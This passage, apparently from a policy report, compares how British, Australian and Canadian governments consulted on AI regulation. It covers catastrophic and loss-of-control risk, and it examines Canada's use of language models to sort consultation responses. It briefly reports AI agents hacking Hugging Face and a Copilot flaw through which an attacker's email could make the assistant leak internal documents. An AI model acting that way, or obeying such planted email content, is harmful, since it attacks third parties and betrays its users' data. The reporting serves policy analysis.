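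The word "could" in their main conclusion leaves the probability open, much as "insufficient evidence to rule out" did in 2023. They were more definite about timing, warning that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". If they are right, the 2024 policy has a serious flaw, because the understanding that ministers were waiting for may come too late for a law to help. They do not say that a British bill is the answer, and their uncertainty is also a reason to avoid rigid rules. But their letter weakens the case for waiting for better evidence before giving officials the power to inspect a model or halt its release.

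### International agreement first

Burnham quoted the letter the next day to the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of other Commons committees, and said the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". Attackers had just forced some of the Department for Work and Pensions' services offline, apparently with the help of AI. Organisations had also reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The rise in reports shows that an ongoing harm is growing, but it is not direct evidence that AI systems will escape control.

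Burnham set up a Cabinet committee on AI and proposed an international "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the compact's four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Byrne said these principles echoed many of those in the business committee's report. The compact's principles are aims for a negotiation and do not yet bind any company.

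Business Quarter reports that Burnham, when asked about an AI bill, indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation, and that the government has set no timetable for one. There is a reasonable case for this order, because the main developers are foreign and shared rules would make it harder for them to avoid strict countries. If Britain legislated alone, a company might delay launching its products there or stop cooperating with the institute, whose access to models depends on goodwill.

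But Britain could start with duties that apply to any company selling a model to British customers, such as reporting serious incidents, and adjust them after an agreement. It would probably need a law eventually anyway, because an agreement between governments does not by itself give officials the power to inspect or fine a company. Burnham hopes to complete the compact at the G20 summit in November 2027, more than four and a half years after the white paper, but has accepted that the world cannot wait until then to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Ministers will have to address the case for domestic powers sooner, in their reply to the business committee, which is due in mid-January 2027 if they keep to the usual 60 days.

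## What did Australia ask, and why were the proposed guardrails dropped?

Australia got further than Britain. In September 2024, its government published ten draft obligations, or "guardrails", for organisations that develop or use high-risk AI, and asked the public about them. Fifteen months later, it stopped work on them. Australian officials began to write about catastrophic harm and loss of control during that time, but this hardly affected the decision to stop.

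### The 2023 discussion paper

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources opened the first consultation on 1 June 2023 with a discussion paper on "safe and responsible AI". It asked 20 questions, mainly to find gaps in existing law, according to *Mind the Gap* (2023), a summary by the law firm Cornwalls. The department first set a deadline of 26 July, then accepted replies until 4 August.

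Officials suggested sorting uses of AI into three tiers. According to Corrs' *Calculated risk*, another law firm's summary, low-risk uses had "limited, reversible or brief" impacts, medium-risk uses had ongoing impacts that were difficult to reverse, and high-risk uses had "systemic, irreversible or perpetual" impacts. The examples of high-risk uses were surgical robots and self-driving cars.

Unusually, these tiers depend mostly on how recoverable a harm is. A surgical robot counts as high-risk, however rarely it fails, because a patient's death is permanent. But the criteria are joined by "or", so the same impact can fit two tiers. If a fault stopped card payments across the country for an hour, the impact would be high-risk because it is systemic, but also low-risk because it is brief.

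Both examples are also uses of AI in a particular setting, so it was unclear where a frontier model with thousands of possible uses belonged. z0u (2023), a blogger who worked on a reply with the AI Safety Melbourne community, thought officials seemed to "underestimate the existential risk posed by AI" and complained that they had not defined "safe and responsible AI". A year later, Good Ancestors, the charity behind the Australian expert survey, made a similar point in *Mandatory Guardrails*, its submission to the next consultation. The charity praised the 2024 paper as much more mature than the first because it acknowledged catastrophic harm.

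Other respondents cared more about enforcement. Reset Tech Australia's *Response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* urged the government to avoid voluntary rules and rules that industry helps to run. ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making, gave the risk-based approach "qualified support" in its *Submission in response to the Discussion Paper on Safe and Responsible AI* (2023) and asked the government to give unions and advocacy groups ways to take action on behalf of others.

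### What officials reported back

The consultation received more than 500 submissions, over 20% of them from individuals, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Another 345 people attended a virtual town hall, and over 200 took part in roundtables.

In January 2024, the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* reported that submissions gave "diverse views on the most significant, urgent and probable risks". Those three adjectives correspond closely to severity, timing and probability, but officials sorted the risks under five other headings: technical faults, opacity, risks specific to one field, systemic risks and unforeseen risks. Systemic risks included dangerous frontier models and the spread of easy-to-use generative AI. Officials did not say how many respondents raised each kind of risk, or which kinds people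 thought probable or urgent.

Officials kept more of the concern about recoverability, writing that the speed and scale of AI made some harms irreversible and that AI-specific rules might therefore be needed. Many respondents wanted such rules to apply before release, for both high-risk uses and frontier models.

Almost all submissions called for government action, and respondents broadly agreed that voluntary commitments were not enough. Industry groups preferred to amend or clarify existing laws, while consumer groups and academics were more likely to want a new AI act. Some respondents doubted that anyone could reliably measure the risks, and expected companies that assessed themselves to underestimate the risks.

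The government promised only to "consider" mandatory safeguards. In one passage, officials said they would consider what safeguards were appropriate, and in another, whether any were, so businesses and campaigners could both find support for their expectations in the document. Meanwhile, the government would draw up a voluntary safety standard and appoint a temporary group of experts.

### The 2024 proposal

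Eight months later, officials were more definite. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) said consultations had shown that the existing regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. The paper proposed two ways for a system to count as high-risk.

The first depended on its use. An organisation would consider possible harm to:

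- a person's human rights
- a person's physical or mental health or safety
- a person's legal position, or something similarly significant
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
- the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law.

It would then consider the "severity and extent" of any such harm. Software that decides whether an applicant is suitable for a job would be high-risk, because it could deny people work and discriminate against whole groups. Software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not be high-risk.

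The severity and extent of a harm covered who and how many people would be affected, how badly, the consequences, the likelihood of harm, and how well any precautions worked. Officials therefore treated likelihood as part of severity, but gave no rule for combining it with the scale of the harm. Two companies might disagree about whether a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing 500 people was high-risk, depending on whether they gave more weight to the deaths or the likelihood. Human Technology Institute (2024), a research institute at the University of Technology Sydney, argued for a risk matrix, a grid that rates a harm by both its likelihood and its severity. Its submission also discussed independent review of companies' own ratings.

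The second way was for general-purpose models, whose uses nobody could fully predict. Officials warned that by the time a harm became foreseeable, "it may be too late to apply preventative measures". They first said this category covered only advanced, highly capable models, but later proposed applying the guardrails to all general-purpose models. They also asked whether to use a threshold instead, such as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ calculations. A small model that summarises emails and drafts letters could fall under the broader proposal but would be far below either threshold.

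An organisation responsible for a high-risk system would have to:

1. publish a process that makes clear who is accountable for following the rules
2. identify risks and reduce them
3. secure the system, and manage the quality and origin of its data
4. test the system, and monitor it once it is in use
5. make sure that people can oversee the system and intervene
6. tell users about AI-enabled decisions, interactions with AI and AI-generated content
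7. let people affected by the system challenge its use or results
8. share information with other organisations in the supply chain
9. keep records that outsiders can use to check compliance
10. complete an assessment that certifies compliance.

The sixth and seventh guardrails would mainly help people with present-day complaints, such as a rejected job applicant. The fourth would do more about catastrophes, because it would require developers of general-purpose models to search for dangerous capabilities by trying to make the models misbehave. Under the second, a developer that found a very severe risk might have to reconsider whether to deploy the system, though the developer would be the first to judge how severe the risk was.

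Officials left open how the rules should treat open-weight models. The Human Technology Institute proposed an extra guardrail requiring a plan to decommission each system safely, but such a plan could not cover copies of open-weight models already in circulation.

Parliament could put the guardrails into law by adding them to existing laws one field at a time, passing a framework law that amended those laws, or passing a single AI act for the whole economy.

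### Catastrophe in a few sentences

Officials gave "potential for catastrophic harm, such as via weaponisation" as one of five features of AI that justified preventing harm rather than dealing with it afterwards. They pointed to climate change, food safety and medicines, where governments have used the precautionary principle, acting against a serious danger before the science is settled. But they did not say how many deaths would count as catastrophic or how likely such a disaster was.

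Officials were even less certain about loss of control. Agents in 2024 had limited abilities, and "a subset of researchers" thought that agents might one day be able to act by themselves. Officials wrote that the severity and likelihood of losing control were unclear because there was little research on either.

The table compares the two Australian papers.

| | Risk tiers, 2023 | Proposals paper, 2024 |
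|---|---|---|
| Severity | "Systemic" impacts are high-risk | Number of people affected and intensity of harm; catastrophe mentioned, with no threshold |
| Probability | Not part of the tiers | One part of "severity and extent", with no figures |
| Timing | How long a harm lasts, but not when it might begin | No dates, but a warning that prevention may come too late |
| Recoverability | The main difference between the tiers | Not listed as a factor in severity; people should be able to reverse some AI decisions |

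Officials had added probability and catastrophe to their criteria but dropped the clearest test of whether a harm could be undone. Two harms that affected the same number of people equally badly could now get the same rating even if only one was permanent.

Most of the evidence in the 2024 paper was about harms that had already happened. Hiring software had favoured men, facial recognition had led to the arrest of an innocent man, and people had uploaded almost 150,000 new deepfake pornographic videos to the main sites in nine months. This evidence made the proposal harder to dismiss as speculative, but it also let opponents argue for improving Australia's existing laws on discrimination, privacy and consumer protection instead.

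### Support, and worries about duplication

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources received over 300 submissions on the guardrails and published most of them, according to its *Published responses*. The privacy regulator, the OAIC, broadly supported the definition of high risk and the guardrails, which it thought fitted well with privacy law.

The bank Westpac was more worried. Financial firms already had to follow extensive rules, many of which applied to AI, and Westpac warned that an overly burdensome regime would hurt innovation and Australia's ability to compete. The Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) quotes Westpac's submission and cites others, including Telstra's and the Commonwealth Bank's, as evidence that many large organisations already managed risk in a similar way. This evidence could support either side, because a law requiring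 the guardrails would bring little benefit to companies that already follow them, but it would also do them little harm and would cover less careful competitors.

### The Productivity Commission's intervention

The Productivity Commission is an independent body that advises the Australian government on economic and social policy. In December 2024, the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, asked it to propose reforms that would raise productivity. In its interim report in August 2025, it recommended pausing the guardrails until agencies had checked existing laws for gaps.

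It divided high-risk uses into three types. Existing law, perhaps with amendments, could deal with some, such as misuse of personal data. New laws that applied to any technology could deal with others, such as sharing sexual images without consent, which Australia had recently banned whether the images were real or fake. Only the remaining uses needed rules specific to AI. The guardrails would have covered all three types, so some companies would have had to satisfy two sets of rules that achieved the same result.

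Medical devices were its best example. The regulator for medicines and devices had found that rules it already enforced closely paralleled all ten guardrails. A company selling an AI diagnostic tool might therefore have had to prove the same things twice, with no benefit to patients.

This is a good argument against an AI act that ignores other laws, but the government had not settled on such an act. The first of its three options was to add the guardrails to existing regulatory regimes, and ministers had said in the interim response that they would use existing requirements where they could. Medical devices are also unusually well regulated. The proposals paper had pointed out that few Australian rules dealt specifically with how companies develop AI.

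The commission's second objection was that most commercial chatbots might count as high-risk by default, even where existing laws worked well. It described the proposed threshold as a number of calculations per second, although thresholds like 10²⁵ normally refer to the total calculations used to train a model. This mistake does not affect the objection, because a low threshold would still have covered many ordinary chatbots.

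Businesses also complained about uncertainty. The AIIA, an industry association, described a "wait-and-see" effect on investment, and the software company MYOB asked when the guardrails would take effect and who would be liable. Ministers could have ended that uncertainty by dropping the guardrails or by passing clear ones. Montu, a healthcare company, feared overreach but added that a lack of clear rules "creates risks of its own". The commission acknowledged that there was little evidence of how much these worries had reduced investment.

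Its method has the same weakness as Britain's reliance on existing regulators, because both start from particular uses of AI. A review of consumer law, for example, is unlikely to reveal that a developer could lose control of a model during testing, because the model has no consumers at that stage.

But the commission kept AI-specific law as a last resort in the final version of *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025). As a comparison, it pointed out that Australia requires each model of car to meet design rules before import, because general laws would not protect people well enough from defective vehicles. Supporters of frontier regulation could make a similar argument about catastrophic harm from frontier models, but they would still have to show that broader rules could not deal with it.

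The interim report drew objections. Gradient Institute (2025), which researches AI safety and ethics, complained that the commission's recommendations on AI "are not about AI", because they rested on general principles of good regulation. The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* accepted that reviews of existing law were important but argued that delaying safeguards until the reviews were finished could expose people to significant harm.

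### The National AI Plan

By late August 2025, members of the prime minister's caucus were also divided over a dedicated AI law, which the government was preparing to abandon, according to Startup Daily's *The Australian government is backing away from its AI regulation plans* (2025). Ed Husic, who had proposed the guardrails, was no longer industry minister. His successor, Tim Ayres, spoke of "an Australian approach".

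Ayres released the National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. Its safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, makes existing laws the foundation of AI regulation and leaves each regulator responsible for its own field. Officials at the Department of Industry, Science and Resources argued that this approach was flexible and used expertise that regulators already had. They listed work on consumer law, online abuse, copyright, health care, medical devices, security and privacy. Some of that work was still going on, so the government had decided to rely on existing laws before it had finished checking them.

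The chapter does not mention the guardrails, so observers described the decision in different ways. Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, reported both that Labor had "dumped" them and that it had paused work on them. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, called it "a major reversal", though they thought avoiding big legal changes made sense given the plan's main goal. That goal was largely economic. Ayres announced that private investments already under way could grow to more than A$100 billion.

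The commission clearly influenced the argument, but its influence on the decision is harder to tell. The department has released one page of a ministerial brief on AI regulation, which mentions the earlier promise to consider mandatory safeguards and is otherwise mostly blacked out. Emails from November 2025 show that a minister's office asked officials to expand the section on workers. Later drafts said that workers and unions "must have a strong voice" in how employers adopt AI. These documents show that ministers cared about one present-day harm, but they do not explain why the guardrails were dropped.

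The plan still includes some discussion of catastrophic risk. Officials expected AI to create "new and unknown threats" and said they would handle a major AI incident under the government's general crisis framework. They also said national security agencies would discuss the prospect of artificial general intelligence with foreign partners. But the safety chapter doesn't mention loss of control or require developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release.

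The government said it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation was needed but, as with the British promise to legislate when confident, it did not say what would trigger this. Greens senator David Shoebridge dismissed the reliance on existing laws as "glib assurances" (Australian Mining Review, *Federal Government’s AI plan ‘abandons’ safety guardrails*). Nicholas Davis of the Human Technology Institute was more positive, telling AAP that the plan "uses all the right language", but he warned that Australians could remain exposed to harm unless reforms followed (*Transformative national AI plan set to be released*).

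A Senate committee had meanwhile been examining how Australia should adopt AI. In 2024, the Australian Electoral Commission gave it examples of AI-generated content in foreign elections, including a phone call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told Americans not to vote in a primary. The Australian Government (2026) answered the committee with the goals of the National AI Plan, which are to attract investment and build the industry, spread the benefits, and keep Australians safe through existing kinds of regulation, responsible practice and international work.

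### An institute without powers

The main new safety measure was an AI Safety Institute, which ministers announced a week before the plan. *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of Department of Industry, Science and Resources briefings released under freedom of information law, describes the institute as a branch of the department with A$29.8 million over four years. One team looks for emerging risks, a second tests advanced models, a third advises agencies, and a fourth tracks how regulators respond to the problems they are told about. Officials planned to start testing frontier models in-house by the end of April 2026.

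The institute studies both "upstream" risks, such as a model's ability to help with an attack, and "downstream" harms, such as a person losing money to a scam. Its scope is broader than the plan's list of existing laws, and the institute gives the government somewhere to send evidence about frontier models.

But like its British counterpart, the institute is not a regulator and has no statutory powers. If it found a dangerous model, ministers and regulators could act only under existing laws. The guardrails would at least have put a duty on the developer before release, though enforcing it against a foreign company might have been difficult.

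The government also gave up its plan for an expert advisory body, according to ADM+S's *Australia’s official plan for AI safety*. This made the institute more important as a source of independent technical advice, even though its staff are public servants in the department that promotes the AI industry. By mid-2026, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia’s plan for AI* described the institute as monitoring and testing advanced AI. The voluntary safety standard has since become guidance with six "essential practices", which companies do not have to follow.

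In July 2026, the attorney-general and the ministers responsible for communications, employment, industry, competition and technology announced a series of AI safety priorities. The Australian Government said these would help AI work better for Australians, "including young people". That is close to the plan's approach of dealing with particular harms to consumers and workers. In the same month, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Australia's existing laws could help a local company seek a remedy after such an attack, but preventing one would depend on how a developer in another country tests and contains its models. The third and fourth guardrails would have covered testing and containment for any developer they could reach.

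## What did Canada ask, and how did 11,300 responses become a strategy?

Canada had also planned an AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but its plan ended before Australia's did. The act was part of a larger bill that died in early 2025, when the government ended the parliamentary session. That October, the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked the public about a national AI strategy. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department in charge, later published a summary and the answers, so outsiders could compare the two.

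### Twenty-six questions

The consultation ran from 1 to 31 October 2025. According to the official summary, ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026), more than 11,300 people and organisations took part, a record for the department. They gave about 64,600 answers to 26 questions, an average of fewer than six each. Respondents were self-selected, and about 83% answered as individuals and 17% for an organisation. Solomon also appointed a task force of 28 experts, who wrote 32 reports, and ISED received almost 300 letters and policy papers that did not follow the questionnaire.

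Officials grouped the questions under eight headings. The five on research and talent, adoption, commercialisation, investment, and infrastructure had 17 questions in total, including one about what would help Canadian companies "own the podium". The other three, on education, security, and "building safe AI systems and strengthening public trust", had three questions each.

The first safety question was how Canada could "build public trust in AI technologies while addressing the risks they present". The second was which "frameworks, standards, regulations and norms" would make AI products trustworthy. The third was how to engage citizens and businesses to promote responsible use and trust in how AI is governed, and who should lead. On security, officials asked about emerging risks, protecting critical infrastructure, and using AI in defence.

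None of these questions covered the severity, likelihood, timing or reversibility of harms. A respondent who feared loss of control could have raised it under safety or security, but only unprompted. Yet officials elsewhere in the government had discussed a rogue superintelligence that March, in the Privy Council Office's scenario workshop.

The first and third safety questions also made public trust a goal, which is different from safety. An advertising campaign could raise trust without making any system safer, and an honest warning about a dangerous model might protect people while lowering their trust.

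### The open letter and the People's Consultation

On 6 November, critics published an open letter, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy* (2025). The political scientist Blair Attard-Frost reports in *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start* that more than 150 individuals and organisations signed it. The signatories wanted ISED to extend the deadline to February 2026, appoint a more representative task force and rewrite the survey, which they thought used leading language and put business interests first. They also objected to Solomon's stated wish to avoid "over-indexing" on preventing harm.

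In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, the law professor Teresa Scassa agreed that a one-month deadline favoured people with time and resources over charities, small businesses and people with full workloads. The task force at first had no Black member, although racial bias is one of the best-documented harms of AI. The government added a Black law student after academics complained.

The signatories listed harms that AI was already causing, such as wrongful arrests, sexual deepfakes of schoolgirls, algorithms that cut workers' pay, and suicides after long conversations with chatbots. They did not mention extinction or loss of control, and they criticised prominent AI "evangelists" whose vision of the future, in their view, came at the expense of people AI was harming now. The consultation's fiercest critics therefore did not fill the gap that officials had left on catastrophic harm.

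The signatories refused to take part, so some of the people most worried about ongoing harm are probably missing from the 64,600 answers. The number missing is unclear because the letter appeared six days after the deadline, and some signatories may already have responded.

Several of them then organised a rival People's Consultation on AI. Local groups could use a guide to hold small consultations at work or school, so one submission might represent many people. The organisers sent 65 submissions to the prime minister, Mark Carney, and two other ministers on 30 March 2026, according to Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026). Several submissions raised job losses. The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association wanted transparency about AI in immigration, policing and national security, and another group suggested taxing corporations that benefit from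 AI. A group of Vancouver parents complained that public debate treated AI as inevitable. The government's survey had no obvious place for that view because it asked how to adopt AI faster. The submissions came too late for ISED's summary but two months before the strategy.

### How software and four language models sorted the answers

ISED processed the official answers in roughly four steps:

1. SimpleSurvey, a Canadian survey program, analysed the open-ended answers for sentiment, keywords and topics.
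2. Four language models (Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash) cleaned up the answers and sorted them into themes and subthemes, as well as by question, heading and sentiment.
3. Staff checked and refined the results at several stages.
4. Officials drafted the summary from the models' output, paraphrasing some passages and copying others.

They treated the task force's reports the same way. Outside researchers commented on the method and suggested how to improve the search for minority opinions.

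The main benefit was speed, since ISED published the results about three months after the deadline. But people could have read everything. At a minute per answer, one person would have needed about 27 working weeks, and ten people less than three. They would then have needed more time to agree on categories and write the summary.

ISED reports "at least a 90% success rate" in sorting answers into specific "intents", meaning roughly what each respondent wanted. At 90%, the models could have missorted about 6,460 answers. The figure does not measure whether the categories were good or whether the finished summary fairly represented the answers in them.

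Errors of this kind matter most for rare views. Suppose 1% of the answers (an invented figure), or 646, warned about loss of control, and the models filed them all under cybersecurity. The overall success rate would fall by only one percentage point, so the method could pass its test even if it missed that view entirely. A separate success rate for each category would reveal the problem, but ISED did not report these rates in the summary.

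Attard-Frost lists other things that ISED left unclear: the instructions it gave the models, the criteria and thresholds for each category, how staff checked the results, why it needed four models, and how much of the summary the models wrote. ISED also left unclear whether it had removed personal information before using the models, and whether any of that information had left the country. Three of the four models came from American companies, even though the strategy was meant to reduce Canada's dependence on foreign technology.

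Scassa is more forgiving about the use of AI. She thinks other governments and departments have almost certainly used it on submissions without telling anyone, and points out that critics could examine ISED's work only because the department had disclosed its method and published the data. ISED (2026) released the public's answers as a dataset alongside the summary, and nobody needed a freedom of information request to see them.

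### What a keyword count can show

The summary doesn't include the number of people who held each view. *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*, an article from the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, gives the example that respondents "strongly emphasized" attracting AI talent, which could mean a few hundred people or most of them. BetaKit asked the minister's office how it had weighted the answers, and a spokesperson referred its reporters to the summary and the data.

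BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* used a short program to search the answers for lists of words on four themes. Language about AI's economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries, and language about its harms in 34.6%. By theme, about 35% of entries mentioned economic growth, 32% ethical harms, 27% environmental harms and 21% productivity. BetaKit concluded that Canadians were as concerned about AI's harms as they were excited about its economic benefits.

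But a keyword shows only what a person mentioned. Suppose someone wrote, "We worry too much about privacy and ethics. My fear is that one day nobody will be able to switch these systems off." "Privacy" and "ethics" were both on BetaKit's list, so the program would record a concern about ethical harm, even though the first sentence dismisses that concern. It would probably miss the real fear, because the second sentence contains no obvious keyword.

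People also picked up words from the questions. The ten most common word families BetaKit found in the responses were ethics, sector, industry, investment, risk, environment, talent, funding, training and education. The first seven appear in the questions. "Environment" appears only in a question about the "business enabling environment", so someone who repeated that phrase might have seemed to be writing about pollution, unless BetaKit screened out such uses.

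A gap of one percentage point is therefore meaningless, since adding or removing a word could reverse it. The count is still useful as a rough measure of scale, because it is hard to argue from it that only a fringe of respondents wrote about harm. It is weaker evidence that officials played down harm. BetaKit noted that the summary put talent and adoption first, but officials had followed the order of the questionnaire.

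### What happened to catastrophic risk

Officials did not mention catastrophe, existential risk, extinction or loss of control in the summary, including its sections on the task force and the extra submissions. They often used the word "control", but usually to mean Canadian ownership of data, computing or intellectual property. They came closest when they reported that charities and other non-government organisations wanted "threat containment policies" and that respondents worried about weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

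| | What it became in the summary |
|---|---|
| Severity | "Ethical, environmental and social harms", with no indication of their size |
| Probability | A division between "optimism" and "skepticism", with no estimates |
| Timing | Warnings about "premature deployment" and an AI bubble, but nothing on when new harms might begin |
| Recoverability | Remedies such as penalties and strict liability, but nothing on damage that nobody could repair |

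*Canada's AI Strategy Should be Focused on Responsible Innovation*, a submission by arcanistzed, discussed "long-term, large-scale harm from AI" and complained that the consultation gave too little weight to safety and national security. Neither ISED nor BetaKit reported how many other respondents raised such harms. Searching the public dataset for "extinction" or "superintelligence" would give only a minimum, since people can describe losing control of AI without using either word.

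The official summary also softened some of the task force's advice. Mary Wells, an engineering dean, wanted "red lines" around uses of AI whose risks were too severe and too poorly understood, according to BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada’s AI task force*. The nearest equivalent in the summary is "tiered risk assessments", which doesn't imply that the top tier is forbidden. But the experts may not have said much about catastrophe either. Sam Ramadori runs LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safe AI, but the proposals BetaKit picked out from Ramadori's report were an alliance of middle powers and more investment in Canadian technology.

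Members also disagreed about regulation. *Members of AI task force call for safety regulations* (Osman, 2026) reports that several wanted AI safety rules in the coming privacy and online harms bills. Daniel Debow, who chairs the group Build Canada, wanted the government to avoid new regulations and apply existing laws. If the government had to make rules, he wanted them "clear and lightweight" and ready within six months, The Logic reported.

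In *An Illusion of Consensus*, the law professor Michael Geist argues that disagreements like this were largely missing from the official account, which made trust look like a goal everyone shared. He used ChatGPT and another AI tool to summarise the reports, so his comparison has some of the same weaknesses as ISED's method. But a person who read the reports for BetaKit reached a similar conclusion, finding that members agreed about Canada's problems and often contradicted one another about solutions.

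### Testimony on extinction

Members of Parliament heard about catastrophic risk much more directly. On 1 December 2025, a month after the consultation closed, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics questioned Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who run the AI safety firm Conjecture (transcript in *Evidence*, 2025).

Leahy told members that superintelligence might arrive by 2030 or sooner and could cause human extinction. He wanted Canada to publicly recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, start negotiating an international ban, and prevent anyone from developing it in Canada.

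Alfour said that AI systems were already good at hacking and persuasion, and that humanity was "edging closer to places from where we cannot really recover". One measure he suggested was the number of people a company needs to develop its next AI system. As that number falls, AI could begin to improve itself faster than anyone could respond.

One member asked whether Canada would fall behind if it stopped and other countries did not. Alfour replied that stopping would not hurt Canada, because no country could control a superintelligence. But if control is possible, as in two of the Ottawa scenarios, a country that stopped might lose a great deal.

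Leahy's opening statement covered severity and timing but gave no probability. Both witnesses have ties to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on superintelligence, and the same member remarked that earlier witnesses had ranged from very worried to very positive. Their testimony therefore doesn't show what most experts or Canadians think. But a reader can see exactly what each witness claimed and how they answered objections, which isn't possible with a summary organised by theme.

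### From the summary to AI for All

The government published its strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026. In the foreword to ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the minister called it "exactly the pragmatic and prudent approach Canadians told us they wanted". This claim is difficult to check without counts of how many respondents held each view. The summary had reported calls for both aggressive investment and strict regulation, so the government could have cited it to support quite different strategies.

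| What respondents wanted, according to the summary | What the strategy promised |
|---|---|
| Certification of AI products | A Trusted AI Certification programme |
| Independent audits | C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, partly to evaluate models, but no general duty to undergo an audit |
| Strict regulation of generative AI, with penalties | New privacy and online safety laws, but no general AI law |
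| Strict liability laws | No commitment |
| Consent and fair pay for creators | C$50 million to help creators use AI |
| Computing under Canadian control | A public supercomputer and support for large data centres |
| Education about AI | Free basic training for all Canadians |

The strategy is most specific about growth. ISED promised another C$700 million for affordable computing for smaller companies, 14 times what it promised the safety institute, and set a target of raising the share of businesses that use AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. Spending is an imperfect measure of priorities, since a strict law can cost the government little, but the strategy gives few details of the planned laws. In *AI strategy includes few measures to head off harms, critics warn* (Osman, 2026), Taylor Owen, a task force member who had advised on safety, said that where the strategy was specific, it was "an AI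 adoption strategy".

Scassa had noticed the calls for regulation getting weaker even before the strategy appeared. In the body of the summary, officials wrote of "meaningful regulation" and "strict regulation", but in the conclusion they mostly wrote of "regulatory clarity", certification, audits and education. She called this a "rather convenient consensus" around where the government was probably heading anyway. The conclusion still mentions strict liability laws, under security, but the strategy does not.

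The strategy includes none of Leahy's three recommendations. Officials promised to work with frontier AI companies to protect Canadians from "cyber and national security threats from advanced AI systems", and to support research into models with safety at their core. They also praised LawZero's work on keeping increasingly capable AI "aligned with human interests". These measures could reduce catastrophic risk, but officials did not present them as a response to it. The money for the safety institute will mostly pay for research, testing and risk tracking. Alfour had told a member who asked about the institute that such measurement was important, but that it was now more important to act.

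ISED cites a finding that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. Officials used it, together with figures on training and knowledge, to argue that low trust and low literacy were holding back adoption. They did not ask what kind of threat people had in mind or whether the fear might be justified, though training could resolve it only if it was mistaken.

### What the consultation can take credit for

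The match between the summary and the strategy doesn't show how much the consultation changed. BetaKit pointed out that Solomon and Carney had argued for Canadian computing, wider use of AI and better access to capital before the consultation began. Respondents may have strengthened the case for these policies, but ministers would probably have adopted them anyway.

The online safety measures may have another cause. In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. It then emerged that the shooter had exchanged troubling messages with ChatGPT, and that OpenAI had deactivated the account without telling the police. Arvind Gupta, a computer scientist on the task force, told Osman that public feeling about AI safety had changed since the autumn, and that this was partly why the strategy took so long. Solomon had planned to publish it by the end of 2025.

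One expert proposal resembles later legislation. Owen (2026), *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force*, focused on making AI and other digital technologies safe and good for democracy. BetaKit reports that Owen wanted the online harms law to cover AI platforms and wanted a new commission to investigate complaints. The government later introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which would place duties on some chatbots as well as on social media. Owen's report may have influenced the bill, but so may the shooting and the culture minister's push for a regulator that could hold companies to account.

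The clearest evidence that the responses influenced the strategy would be an early draft that officials changed after reading them. Without one, we can only tell which requests the government met. For example, creators asked for control over their work and payment for its use, and the government gave them a programme to help them use AI.

### The 2026 transparency consultation

Seven weeks after releasing the strategy, the Government of Canada (2026) opened a second consultation, on transparency, which ran from 23 July to 23 September. It covered labels for AI-generated content, notices telling people they are dealing with an AI system, information about how systems work, serious incidents, and AI agents.

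ISED's discussion paper, *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency* (2026), cited polls and the 2025 consultation as evidence that Canadians worried particularly about privacy, jobs, false information and AI's environmental footprint. The themes that language models had found in the 2025 consultation therefore helped set the agenda for the next one. If the models had missed a worry about catastrophe, the discussion paper was likely to omit it too.

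Even so, these questions were better suited to serious harm than the 2025 questions. Officials asked whether the public and the government knew enough about "AI risks, incidents, and potential future harms", how to define a serious incident, who should report one, and who should collect the reports. They also asked how to persuade companies to report when doing so might expose them to lawsuits.

The paper described aviation as a possible model. Its voluntary, confidential system protects people who report safety problems from most liability, and the industry learns from the shared data. A similar system for AI might reveal more near misses, which would help prevent a catastrophe. But people already injured by an AI system may need those confidential records to win compensation. The paper left open whether Canada should choose compulsory reporting, no-fault reporting or a mixture.

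A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot showed why the definition matters. Researchers found in January 2025 that the flaw would have let an attacker's email make the program send out internal documents. They told Microsoft, which fixed it before anyone made it public that June. A law that covered only incidents that harmed someone would miss a case like this, while one that required immediate publication might have alerted attackers.

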